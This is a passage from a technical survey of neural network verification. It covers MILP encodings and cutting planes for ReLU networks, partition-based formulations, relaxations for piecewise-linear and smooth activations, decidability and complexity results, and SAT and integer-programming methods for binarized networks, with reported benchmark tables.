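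- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z

If a = 1, the second line forces s_i = t_i, so y = z. If a = 0, the first line forces s_i = 0, so y = 0. If a is a fraction such as 0.3, the solution is a weighted average of two real states of the neuron, an active one with contributions s_i/0.3 and weight 0.3, and an inactive one with contributions (t_i − s_i)/0.7 and weight 0.7. Every point of the relaxation is therefore an average of real states, so the encoding is ideal. However, it is large because each neuron needs its own copy of every input.

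Anderson and colleagues removed the copies. Each s_i has two ceilings, U_i·a from the first line and t_i − L_i·(1 − a) from the second, so

y ≤ b·a + Σ min(U_i·a, t_i − L_i·(1 − a)).

A minimum is not linear, but it is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, one for each way of picking a ceiling for every input. If I is the set of inputs for which we pick the second ceiling, the inequality is

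y ≤ Σ_{i in I} (t_i − L_i·(1 − a)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} U_i)·a.

With n inputs there are 2^n such sets. The empty set gives y ≤ u·a and the full set gives y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), which are the two upper bounds in the standard encoding. The other sets give new inequalities, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of these is redundant. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, the inequalities from all the sets form an ideal encoding with one binary variable and no copies of the inputs.

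A neuron with n inputs has 2^n inequalities, too many to write out when n is in the hundreds, but a solver needs only the few that its current solution violates. It can find the most violated one in time proportional to n by computing both ceilings for each input, keeping the smaller, and adding these to b·a. If y exceeds the total, the inequality built from those smaller ceilings is the most violated; otherwise, every inequality in the family holds.

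In the two-neuron example, the two mixed subsets give bounds in which a cancels:

- ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ min(x1 + 1, x2 + 1)
- ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ min(x1 + 1, 1 − x2)

The first neuron is at most x2 + 1 and the second at most 1 − x2, so their sum is at most 2. That is the true maximum, and the relaxation proves it without branching.

A solver would find these bounds in steps. Suppose the first linear program returns x1 = x2 = 1 with the bound of 3, so that the second neuron has y = 1 and a = 0.5. Its smaller ceilings are 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, which add up to 0, so the routine adds the inequality y ≤ 1 − x2. The next linear program still reaches 3, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where it overestimates the first neuron's output. The routine adds y ≤ x2 + 1 for that neuron, and the third linear program gives 2. The original search took five linear programs.

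*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same hull without the binary variable, for use in approximate verifiers. Earlier fast verifiers could be no tighter than the triangle relaxation of each neuron. The paper's method is almost as simple to run as those verifiers, and it outperformed even exact optimisation over the triangles.

An ideal encoding of each neuron does not make the encoding of the network ideal. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 0.5, at x = 0.5. Both neurons have one input, so the standard encoding is already ideal for each, and no further constraint on a single neuron can tighten the relaxation. But at x = 0.5 the first neuron's triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.75 while the second neuron outputs 0, so the relaxation's bound is 0.75 and the solver has to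 branch.

### What the extra inequalities bought

Anderson and colleagues tested their inequalities on a small MNIST network with 676 ReLUs in a convolutional layer and 16 in a dense one. They trained the network once normally and once with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. They drew 100 test images, paired each with a random wrong digit, and used Gurobi to find the largest margin by which the wrong digit could win at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per run. The times are geometric means that count a timeout as 1,800 seconds, and the gap is the remaining difference between the best bound and the best solution found.

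| Encoding | Normal training: time (s) | Gap | ℓ1 penalty: time (s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Gurobi's own cuts off | 1,800 | 125.6% | 1,646 | 21.5% |
| Standard, Gurobi's own cuts on | 1,233 | 6.0% | 435 | 1.8% |
| One copy of each input per neuron | 890 | 1.3% | 1,120 | 3.0% |
| Standard plus violated inequalities | 174 | 0.5% | 9 | 0% |

Cuts are inequalities that a solver adds during the search to exclude fractional solutions. In the last row, the new family replaces Gurobi's general-purpose cuts. The gain is about sevenfold on the first network and 47-fold on the second.

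Unstable ReLUs seem to explain the difficulty of the first network better than dense weights, the main cause that Anderson and colleagues give. The penalty raised the share of zero weights only from 0.3% to 4%, but it raised the share of stable ReLUs from 27.8% to 73.1%, which removes most of the binary variables.

In the conference version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues also tried a larger network, with convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 100 neurons, at ε = 10/256. They compared only the bounds available before branching. A proof of robustness needs a bound below 0.

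| Encoding | Bound before branching | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Gurobi's own cuts off | 302 | 3 |
| Standard plus violated inequalities | 255 | 8 |
| Standard, Gurobi's own cuts on | 247 | 613 |
| One copy of each input per neuron | none | 1,800 (timed out) |

Gurobi's general cuts gave slightly tighter bounds than the new inequalities but took 75 times as long. With the encoding that uses copies, Gurobi could not finish even the first linear program in half an hour. Even with the better relaxation of single neurons, the bound on this network was 255, far from the 0 needed for a proof.

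### Groups of inputs

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise between no copies and one copy per input. It divides a neuron's n inputs into N groups, adds up the contributions within each group, and splits the group totals into active and inactive parts as above. Each neuron then needs N extra variables instead of n.

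The relaxation matches that of the standard encoding when all inputs are in one group, and it is the convex hull when each input has its own group. For N groups between these extremes, it is as tight as the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues for the 2^N subsets of inputs that contain all or none of each group. Merging two groups always loosens the relaxation.

The choice of groups also affects how tight the encoding is. Suppose the weights are 1, 1, 100 and 100, split into two groups, and each input lies between 0 and 1. Pairing each small weight with a large one gives constraints such as x1 + 100·x3 ≤ 101·a, which barely restrict x1. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the weights and group similar ones together. In their tests, this beat both random groups and deliberately mixed ones. When they also tightened bounds with linear programs, badly chosen groups did worse than the standard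 encoding.

Grouping also lets a linear program bound a group's total directly, accounting for dependencies among the group's inputs, which the hull above ignores. Each neuron needs 2N + 2 of these linear programs.

Tsay and colleagues ran robustness proofs on 100 images per setting, with a limit of 3,600 seconds per image. The networks have two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons, and the larger version has twice as many filters. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each cell gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the mean seconds on the problems that all three encodings solved.

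| Network | ε | Standard | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | 0.05 | 82 (199) | 92 (27) | 90 (52) |
| MNIST, smaller | 0.075 | 30 (633) | 52 (140) | 42 (282) |
| MNIST, larger | 0.1 | 1 (505) | 5 (135) | 5 (246) |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 0.01 | 98 (119) | 100 (26) | 100 (45) |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 0.007 | 80 (301) | 95 (85) | 68 (929) |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 0.01 | 40 (744) | 72 (176) | 35 (1,041) |

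Using two groups beat the standard encoding everywhere. Using four was always slower than using two, and on the larger CIFAR-10 network it solved fewer problems than the standard encoding did. That network has 4,852 neurons, the most of the four networks, and each extra group adds a variable for every unstable neuron.

The same pattern appeared when the task was to find the worst change to an image, with pixel changes adding up to at most 5. On an MNIST network with two dense layers of 100 neurons, the standard encoding solved 38 of 100 problems, two groups solved 59, four solved 48, ten solved 31 and twenty solved 22. Writing out the 2^N inequalities instead of adding variables solved only 7 problems with five groups and none with ten. The best number of groups depends on the problem. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, four groups solved 85 problems, two solved 69 and the standard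 encoding solved 62.

Before the search began, Tsay and colleagues also added one of Anderson and colleagues' inequalities per neuron to the standard encoding, choosing the most violated. On the problems of finding worst changes, this raised the number solved from 38 to 51 on the dense MNIST network but lowered it from 62 to 45 on the dense CIFAR-10 network. It never helped in the robustness proofs, where the number solved fell in seven of eight settings, in one of them from 98 to 80.

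This is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold gain above, but the experiments differ. Tsay and colleagues had already tightened the bounds with linear programs, used a newer version of Gurobi, and added one round of inequalities that stayed in the model. Anderson and colleagues let Gurobi manage the inequalities during the search. Much of what the inequalities would have excluded in Tsay and colleagues' experiments had probably been excluded already, while every linear program still had to include them.

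*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the standard encoding as the most widely used in the literature, despite the stronger alternatives. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity.

### Fan-in as a design choice

Fan-in affects both how much the standard encoding can lose and how much work the repair takes. The loss of γn/2 assumes weights of 1, but networks with more inputs per neuron usually have smaller weights. With weights of 1/√n, a common scale at the start of training, the loss is γ√n/2, which still grows with n but more slowly.

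Fan-in varies by layer in the larger network of Anderson and colleagues. Both convolutional layers use 4 × 4 filters, but a neuron has 16 inputs in the first and 256 in the second, because each second-layer filter covers all 16 channels that the first layer produces. A neuron in the dense layer has 800 inputs.

| Layer | Neurons | Fan-in | Subset inequalities per neuron | Copied inputs in the layer |
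|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2,704 | 16 | 65,536 | 43,264 |
| Second convolution | 800 | 256 | about 10^77 | 204,800 |
| Dense | 100 | 800 | about 10^241 | 80,000 |

The copies total about 328,000 variables if no neuron is stable, compared with roughly 4,400 continuous variables in the standard encoding, which is why the version with copies never got started. A neuron in the dense layer needs more copies than one in any other layer, but the second convolution needs the most in total because it has eight times as many neurons as the dense layer. A small filter therefore keeps the number of copies low only if the layer before it has few channels. Splitting the inputs into two groups also helps more when the filter is small, because each group has 8 inputs for a neuron in the first layer and 400 for one in the dense layer.

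A designer can therefore make neurons easier to encode tightly by using small filters with few channels, or by training weights to exactly zero, since an input with zero weight drops out of every inequality. It is less certain how much solving time this saves, because neither group of researchers varied fan-in while holding the number of unstable neurons fixed, and the ℓ1 experiment changed both.

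## Other activation functions, piecewise-linear and smooth

Replacing the ReLU can change three easily measured properties of a neuron's encoding: the number of linear pieces, the number of binary variables an unstable neuron needs, and the area of the relaxation for given pre-activation bounds. A larger area means the relaxation allows more false outputs. The area is computed with the output as a function of the pre-activation z alone, so it leaves out the extra looseness that comes with fan-in.

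### Two linear pieces

Suppose an activation passes through 0 and has slope p for negative z and slope q for positive z. The relaxation of an unstable neuron is then the triangle with corners (l, p·l), (0, 0) and (u, q·u), and its area is

½·|q − p|·(−l)·u.

The ReLU has slopes 0 and 1, so its triangle has area 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1. The leaky ReLU replaces the slope of 0 with a small positive slope, such as 0.1, so that it returns z when z is positive and 0.1·z when z is negative. This reduces the area to 0.45. The area falls further as the function nears a straight line, to 0.25 at a slope of 0.5 and 0.05 at a slope of 0.9. It reaches 0 at a slope of 1, but then the whole network computes only an affine function. The absolute value has slopes −1 and 1, so its area is 1, twice that of the ReLU.

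Both functions need only one binary variable, because a single ReLU is enough to express each of them:

- leaky ReLU with slope s: s·z + (1 − s)·ReLU(z)
- absolute value: 2·ReLU(z) − z

The leaky ReLU and the absolute value use the same four inequalities as ReLU(z), plus one linear equation that converts the ReLU's output to theirs. The relaxation error is 1 − s times the ReLU's for the leaky ReLU, where s is its slope for negative inputs, and twice the ReLU's for the absolute value.

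A 10% smaller error may not reduce the verification work. In the two-neuron example, switching to leaky ReLUs with slope 0.1 leaves the true maximum at 2 and lowers the root bound from 3 to 2.9, but proving y ≤ 2.5 still takes five nodes.

An inactive ReLU outputs 0 and can be left out of the encoding, but an inactive leaky ReLU still outputs 0.1·z. The leaky ReLU also widens interval bounds. If z ranges from −c to c, the output interval has width c for a ReLU and 1.1·c for the leaky version. In a network with symmetric intervals, this extra 10% per layer makes the bounds about 2.6 times as wide after ten layers as with ReLUs.

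The absolute value can do better than its area suggests. In the earlier chain, each layer computed 2|z| − 1 with two ReLUs, and the interval bounds roughly doubled at each layer. One absolute-value neuron computes the same function with one binary variable instead of two. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bounds on the next layer are −1 and 1, which is exact at every depth. This chain is an ideal case for the absolute value, and a trained network may not suit it as well.

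### The larger of two sums

A maxout neuron computes two weighted sums, a and b, and returns the larger. MaxMin is a variant that takes neurons in pairs and returns both the larger and the smaller value. One ReLU is enough for both outputs:

- max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)
- min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

A MaxMin layer therefore needs at most one binary variable for every two neurons, half the maximum for a ReLU layer of the same width. A pair is stable if the sign of a − b is the same for all allowed inputs.

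Subtracting the weights of two linear functions before bounding their difference can give tighter bounds. With a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2 and inputs between −1 and 1, the difference a − b equals 2·x2, which ranges from −2 to 2. Bounding a and b separately gives each an interval from −2 to 2, and subtracting those intervals gives the looser range −4 to 4.

The standard encoding can allow the maximum of a and b to exceed both values. If a and b are inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle for a − b allows ReLU(a − b) = 1 at a = b = 1, which makes the maximum, b + ReLU(a − b), equal to 2. The subset inequalities from the previous section include ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b, which lowers it to 1. Anderson and colleagues show that their sharp and ideal encodings coincide for the maximum of two affine functions, so no encoding of a single such neuron can be tighter.

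### Staircases

In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) extend the same approach to activations with many pieces. They call a piecewise-linear function a staircase if every piece has slope 0 or one common slope s. The ReLU and its clipped version are staircases, and so are quantised activations, which round their output to a few levels so that it fits in a few bits.

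A quantised activation with k steps can use one binary variable per step. If step i covers pre-activations from h_(i−1) to h_i and outputs d_i, the constraints are:

- a_1 + … + a_k = 1
- h_0·a_1 + … + h_(k−1)·a_k ≤ z ≤ h_1·a_1 + … + h_k·a_k
- y = d_1·a_1 + … + d_k·a_k

Every point of the relaxation is a weighted average of points on the steps, so this encoding is sharp when z is the only input. Steps outside the pre-activation bounds need no variable.

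For example, a two-bit activation might return 0 for negative z and 1 for z above 1, and round z to the nearest third in between. A five-bit version would round to the nearest multiple of 1/31. The table compares them with the earlier functions for z between −1 and 1.

| Activation | Linear pieces | Binary variables | Relaxation area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
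| Absolute value | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| MaxMin, with z = a − b | 2 | 1 per pair | 0.50 |
| Two-bit staircase | 4 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Five-bit staircase | 32 | 32 | 0.52 |

Finer steps make the relaxation tighter but leave fewer neurons stable. If z lies between 0.2 and 0.45, the two-bit neuron always returns 1/3 and needs no binary variables, while the five-bit neuron can return any of nine values.

A MILP can only describe closed sets, so at a jump between steps the encoding has to allow both values. For example, if the two-bit activation rounds 0.5 up to 2/3, its output is at least 2/3 for z from 0.5 to 1, but the encoding also allows z = 0.5, y = 1/3. A proof based on the encoding is still valid, but a counterexample exactly at a jump may be false. Running the network on the counterexample shows whether it is real.

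With several inputs, an ideal encoding can again need exponentially many inequalities. For a staircase function with n inputs and k steps, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's routine finds a violated inequality in time proportional to n·log(n) + max(n, k). It also handles other continuous piecewise-linear functions, because each is a sum of staircase functions, at most one for each distinct slope. The leaky ReLU and the absolute value, for example, are each a sum of two.

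They tested this on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. First they solved only the LP relaxation. The table shows how many of 150 images they proved robust with the standard big-M encoding and with the strong one.

| Activation | Steps | ε = 0.016: standard / strong | ε = 0.032: standard / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit | 4 | 112 / 113 | 28 / 29 |
| Three-bit | 8 | 125 / 125 | 27 / 29 |
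| Four-bit | 16 | 126 / 126 | 25 / 34 |
| Five-bit | 32 | 138 / 140 | 33 / 44 |

The strong encoding helps most when there are many steps and large changes to the image, and it took at most about 0.3 seconds longer per image on average.

The exact tests used only ten images per setting. At ε = 0.008, the solver finished within the two-minute limit on the two-bit network but not on the three-bit or four-bit ones. The strong encoding reduced the average search tree on the two-bit network from about 3,900 nodes to 3,000, but the solver took 2.84 seconds either way, and finding the inequalities added 1.14 seconds. At ε = 0.016, the solver reached its three-minute limit on all three networks. The strong encoding left smaller gaps in each case that timed out, but the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

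Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's encoding was slower in the only setting where the exact solver finished, so these timings don't support their conclusion that it is faster in most exact tests. The relaxation generally proved more on networks with finer steps, while the exact solver finished only on the network with the coarsest steps. Each network was trained separately, so the number of steps may not fully explain these differences.

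### Why a MILP cannot represent a curve

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) states the usual condition for exact verification, which is that the network, the input set and the property should all be piecewise-linear. This condition alone does not show that exact verification requires piecewise-linear activations.

A MILP cannot exactly encode a curved activation function. Once every binary variable has a value, the remaining constraints are linear and describe a set with flat sides, so a MILP with finitely many binary variables describes a finite collection of such sets. Any of these sets that lies on the graph of an activation is a point or a straight segment, and finitely many of those cannot form a curved arc. This rules out exact MILP encodings of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies z by the probability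 that a standard normal variable is below z.

One workaround is to join points on the curve with straight segments, but then the solver verifies a different network. The error of a segment over an input interval of width h is at most M·h²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. For the sigmoid, M is about 0.096, so intervals of width 1 give errors of up to 0.012. If 100 such neurons feed an output with weights of 1 or −1, the output can be wrong by up to 1.2. Halving the interval width reduces that to 0.3 but doubles the number of pieces.

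Adding the approximation error as a band around each segment makes proofs valid for the original network. But a counterexample may use values in the band that the original neuron never takes, so the method is approximate even if the solver finishes.

### Branching on a curve

Branch and bound needs only a valid bound on each subproblem and a way to split those that remain open, so the activation does not have to be piecewise linear. For a smooth activation, it can split a neuron's interval [l, u] at some point and relax the curve separately on each side.

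Splitting an unstable ReLU at 0 removes its relaxation error completely, but splitting a smooth activation function only reduces the error. The table shows the area of the tightest relaxation, the convex hull, for z between −1 and 1, and the total area after dividing the interval into equal parts.

| Activation | Whole interval | Two halves | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
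| GELU | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| tanh | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

After the first few splits, each further halving cuts the area to about a quarter. The sigmoid's area is small partly because its slope never exceeds 0.25. That small slope also means later layers may need larger weights, which magnify the error again.

Smooth neurons also have no exact equivalent of a stable neuron. The closest is a saturated neuron, such as a sigmoid whose output stays near 0 or 1 for all allowed inputs. Bassan and colleagues merge saturated neurons into one and bound the resulting error, which shrinks the network but makes the analysis approximate.

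Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built GenBaB, a branch-and-bound verifier for smooth functions, including products such as those in transformers. GenBaB bounds a subproblem without solving a linear program. It places one straight line above each activation and one below, then passes these lines back through the network to the input.

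With smooth functions, a verifier must also choose where to split each interval, and the midpoint can be a poor choice. For a ReLU with bounds −1 and 3, a split at the midpoint, 1, leaves an unstable part from −1 to 1, while a split at 0 leaves no error. GELU also bends most sharply at 0, so the midpoint can be poor for it too. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points once per network, for many possible pairs of bounds, and stores them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60%.

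Does such a search always end? Take a neuron that squares its input z, which lies between 0 and 1, and let the network's output be

z² − (2/3)·z + 1/9.

This equals (z − 1/3)², so it is never negative. Suppose the verifier bounds z² from below by its tangent at the midpoint of each interval, which is the linear lower bound with the least area between it and the curve. The lower bound on the output is then −0.139 for the whole interval. Repeated halving gives worst-case bounds of −0.035, −0.0087 and −0.0022, which approach 0 but never reach it. Proving that the output is at least −0.01 therefore takes seven nodes, but the search for a proof that it is at least 0 never ends.

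More generally, if the relaxations approach the true functions as the intervals shrink, and the search keeps splitting every interval, the search eventually settles any property that holds or fails by some margin. Without a margin, it may run forever, whereas a ReLU search still terminates.

A better line, the tangent at z = 1/3, settles this example by giving a lower bound of exactly 0. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) presents SLiR, a method that looks for such lines automatically. It picks a slope, shifts the line until it lies entirely above or below the curve, and then adjusts the slope to improve the bound on the network's output. Every slope gives a valid line after the shift, so adjusting it cannot invalidate a proof. But two straight lines per neuron can still leave a gap in a larger network.

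### Whether any exact method always ends

The square is easy to analyse, but the sigmoid and tanh lead to an open problem in logic. In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is an algorithm for verifying networks whose activations can include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

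An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, because both functions are formulas in exponentials. Reducing Tarski's problem to verification requires the network's constraints to reproduce multiplication. The set presumably includes NLReLU because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to end with a correct answer on smooth networks.

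Verification is known to be decidable for some networks with smooth activations. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on networks that control physical systems, proves this for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. For piecewise-linear activations, verification is always decidable. Sälzer and Lange showed that it stays in NP, so a yes answer always has a short certificate.

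Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, collect results on how hard exact verification is for other smooth functions, mostly from Wurm's earlier work. The results use the class ∃R, which contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If networks may also contain neurons that pass a value on unchanged, exact verification is:

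- ∃R-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, such as the square
- ∃R-hard for any activation that matches a non-linear polynomial on some interval
- ∃R-hard for several activations that can express the exponential on some interval, including arctan, the Gaussian and ELU, which is z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z

These problems seem harder than NP because their solutions may be impossible to write as fractions, as with z² = 2, which has only irrational solutions. A list of linear pieces can serve as a certificate for a ReLU network, but a curve has no linear pieces to list. It is not known whether ∃R is larger than NP, so ∃R-hardness doesn't prove the claim by Bournez and colleagues that exact verification falls outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes built on NP.

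### Why a tolerance makes the problem easier

A tolerance avoids the need for exact solutions. Let A be the set of outputs that violate the property, and let δ be a small positive number. The tolerant version of the problem asks for one of two answers:

- yes, if some allowed input brings the output within δ of A
- no, if every allowed input keeps the output more than 2δ away from A

If neither condition holds, either answer is acceptable.

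An input written with a limited number of digits is a short certificate for a yes answer. A checker runs the network on this input with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the computed output is within 1.5δ of A. The computed distance is at most 1.25δ when the true distance is at most δ, and more than 1.75δ when the true distance is more than 2δ, so the rounding error never changes the answer. The exact problem has no gap between the yes and no cases, so the same error could change the answer.

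Bournez and colleagues prove that the tolerant problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU, ELU and most other common activations, even with only six neurons per layer. It is NP-hard because smooth neurons can approximate a ReLU network to within δ/4, so a fast method for the tolerant problem would also solve hard ReLU problems.

In this version, a no answer proves that the original property holds, but a yes answer may be a false alarm, because the output may come within 2δ of A without reaching it.

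### Measured success on smooth networks

Kern and colleagues compared six smooth activations on convolutional networks of the same size, using 100 images per network and allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images survived a gradient-based attack, which is the most that could be proved robust. It also shows how many α-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, and SLiR each proved robust without branching.

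| Activation | MNIST: survived | α-CROWN | SLiR | CIFAR-10: survived | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| Swish, z·sigmoid(z) | 86 | 47 | 76 | 61 | 5 | 23 |
| Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 92 | 6 | 66 | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 95 | 9 | 86 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| AtanSq, arctan(z)² − z | 88 | 3 | 25 | 59 | 3 | 16 |
| LogLog, 1 − e^(−e^z) | 85 | error | 32 | 39 | error | 28 |

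Verification results depend on the tool as well as the activation function. α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation for GELU, but it breaks Mish down into elementary functions and relaxes each separately, which loosens the bounds. Mish looks almost impossible to verify on MNIST with α-CROWN, but comes fairly close to GELU with SLiR. The ranking of functions also depends on the dataset, since LiSHT had the most proofs on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

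On a second set of MNIST networks, with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR proved 33 images robust for sigmoid, 21 for tanh and 64 for ELU. The sigmoid and tanh networks came from an existing benchmark, but Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves, so training may explain part of the difference.

Neither comparison includes a ReLU network, so they don't show how much verification success a designer loses by choosing a smooth activation. They don't compare ordinary accuracy either, and the closest measure is the number of images that survived the attack. The LogLog network had the most proofs on CIFAR-10 (28), but only 39 of its images survived the attack, compared with 56 to 61 for the other five activations. An activation can therefore look easy to verify even when the network is less accurate or less robust.

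## Binarized networks

The staircase activations above round each neuron's output to a few levels. A binarized network uses only two levels, −1 and 1, and restricts every weight to the same two values. Each weight then needs one bit of memory, and bit operations replace most of the arithmetic, which suits small embedded devices. The last layer still produces an ordinary number for each class, and the largest number determines the label.

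### A neuron that counts

Take a neuron with n inputs x_j, weights w_j and bias b that returns 1 if Σ w_j·x_j + b ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The product w_j·x_j is 1 if the input matches its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If c inputs match, the other n − c do not, and the sum is c − (n − c) = 2c − n. The neuron therefore returns 1 exactly when

c ≥ (n − b)/2.

Since c is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up to a whole-number threshold k.

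Let the Boolean variable p_j be true exactly when x_j = 1. An input with weight 1 matches when p_j is true, and an input with weight −1 matches when p_j is false. Each match condition is therefore a literal, meaning a variable or its negation, and the neuron's output v is true if and only if at least k of the n literals are true.

For example, let the weights be 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and the bias −0.4. Then (5 + 0.4)/2 = 2.7, so k = 3, and v is true if and only if at least three of these are true:

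p1, not p2, p3, p4, not p5.

The inputs 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 make the first, third and fifth literals true, so the neuron returns 1. The original formula also gives 1, because the weighted sum is 1 and 1 − 0.4 is positive. Any bias in [−1, 1) gives the same threshold. A weight of zero, which some variants allow, removes its literal from the list.

### From counts to clauses

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals to be true. The five-input neuron needs 20 clauses. Ten of them require that if v is true, any three of the five literals include a true one. The other ten require v to be true if any three of the literals are true.

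With n = 100 inputs and a threshold of k = 50, this method would need about 10^29 clauses. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use a running count instead in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. They add a variable r(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i literals are true". It is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1) are both true. The neuron's output v equals r(n, k). This takes about n·k extra variables, or 5,000 here.

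The same counting works for the comparison between two classes in the last layer, and a few true-false variables can represent each pixel's allowed grey levels. No real-valued quantity remains, so the solver doesn't need linear programs. It sets a variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a counterexample or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. These learned clauses prune the search, as bounds do in branch and bound.

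Whole-number counts also avoid the rounding errors that can invalidate certificates for ReLU networks, as *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) emphasises. Computing the thresholds could still introduce rounding, but a network that stores the whole-number thresholds computes exactly what the formula describes.

Narodytska and colleagues compared a SAT solver with an integer programming solver on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons and 95.7% accuracy. They allowed each pixel to change by one grey level and gave each solver 300 seconds per image. The SAT solver settled 180 of 200 images and the integer programming solver settled 130.

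### Why the integer program starts from a weak bound

The integer program represents true and false as 1 and 0, so that c is a sum of variables, and needs only two inequalities per neuron:

- c ≥ k·v
- c ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1)·v

The constraints require c ≥ k when v = 1 and c ≤ k − 1 when v = 0. In the LP relaxation, v can take any value in [0, 1] between (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1) and c/k.

If every input variable is ½, c is 2.5 for the five-input neuron and v can be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. For the neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, v can be anything from 1/51 to 1. The v of each neuron in the layer can vary over its range independently of the others. So once all the variables in one layer can be ½, the relaxation barely constrains the layers after it.

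A tighter encoding of each neuron doesn't solve this. A neuron is on when all its literals are true and off when they are all false. Its convex hull contains the average of these two valid states, where every variable is ½. When the inputs are all ½, the hull allows the same range of v as the two inequalities do.

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, instead derive constraints one layer at a time. For each neuron, they compute the largest and smallest counts that the allowed changes to the image can produce. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the neuron is stable and they fix its variable. They then look for pairs of unfixed neurons in the same layer that cannot produce some combination of outputs. For example, if two neurons can never both be on, they add v1 + v2 ≤ 1. They check each pair by solving a small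 integer program that covers one layer and has no big-M constants. They also merge the programs for the nine wrong digits into one.

The experiments used nine networks trained on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers. Gurobi had an hour to solve each problem, and ε limited the sum of all pixel changes. The table covers 445 problems, and its averages are geometric means that count a timeout as an hour.

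| Integer program | Problems solved | Time (s) | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program for all wrong digits | 376 | 211.7 | 9,228 |
| With convex hull inequalities for each neuron | 370 | 258.9 | 9,501 |
| With stable neurons fixed | 388 | 40.6 | 78 |
| With stable neurons fixed and pair constraints | 431 | 25.5 | 7 |

The hull inequalities made the solver slightly slower, as the argument about ½ would suggest. The pair constraints helped most on the deeper networks.

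Higher accuracy came with less provable robustness. The smallest network classified 92.5% of test images correctly, and the best method proved robustness up to an average total change of 7.23. The largest network reached 97.7%, but the average fell to 3.88, less than the total change from turning four of the 784 pixels from black to white. Kim and Luedtke tested only binarized networks on MNIST, so their results don't show how the method would do on CIFAR-10 or how real-valued networks would compare.

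### Changing the network to suit the solver

A dense binarized network is also hard for a SAT solver. Every input has a non-zero weight, so each count is long and needs many extra variables. The solver can also deduce little until a neuron's output is fixed. For example, if two of the five-input neuron's literals are false, the other three must be true when the neuron is on, but nothing follows while its output is unknown.

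*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changed training to address both problems. It set weights to zero if their underlying real values were small, and added a training term that favours stable neurons. Some networks also had an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. All had hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The formula sizes below are for pixel changes of up to 5 grey levels.

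| Training | MNIST accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.5% | 623,000 | not solved |
| Sparse | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 |
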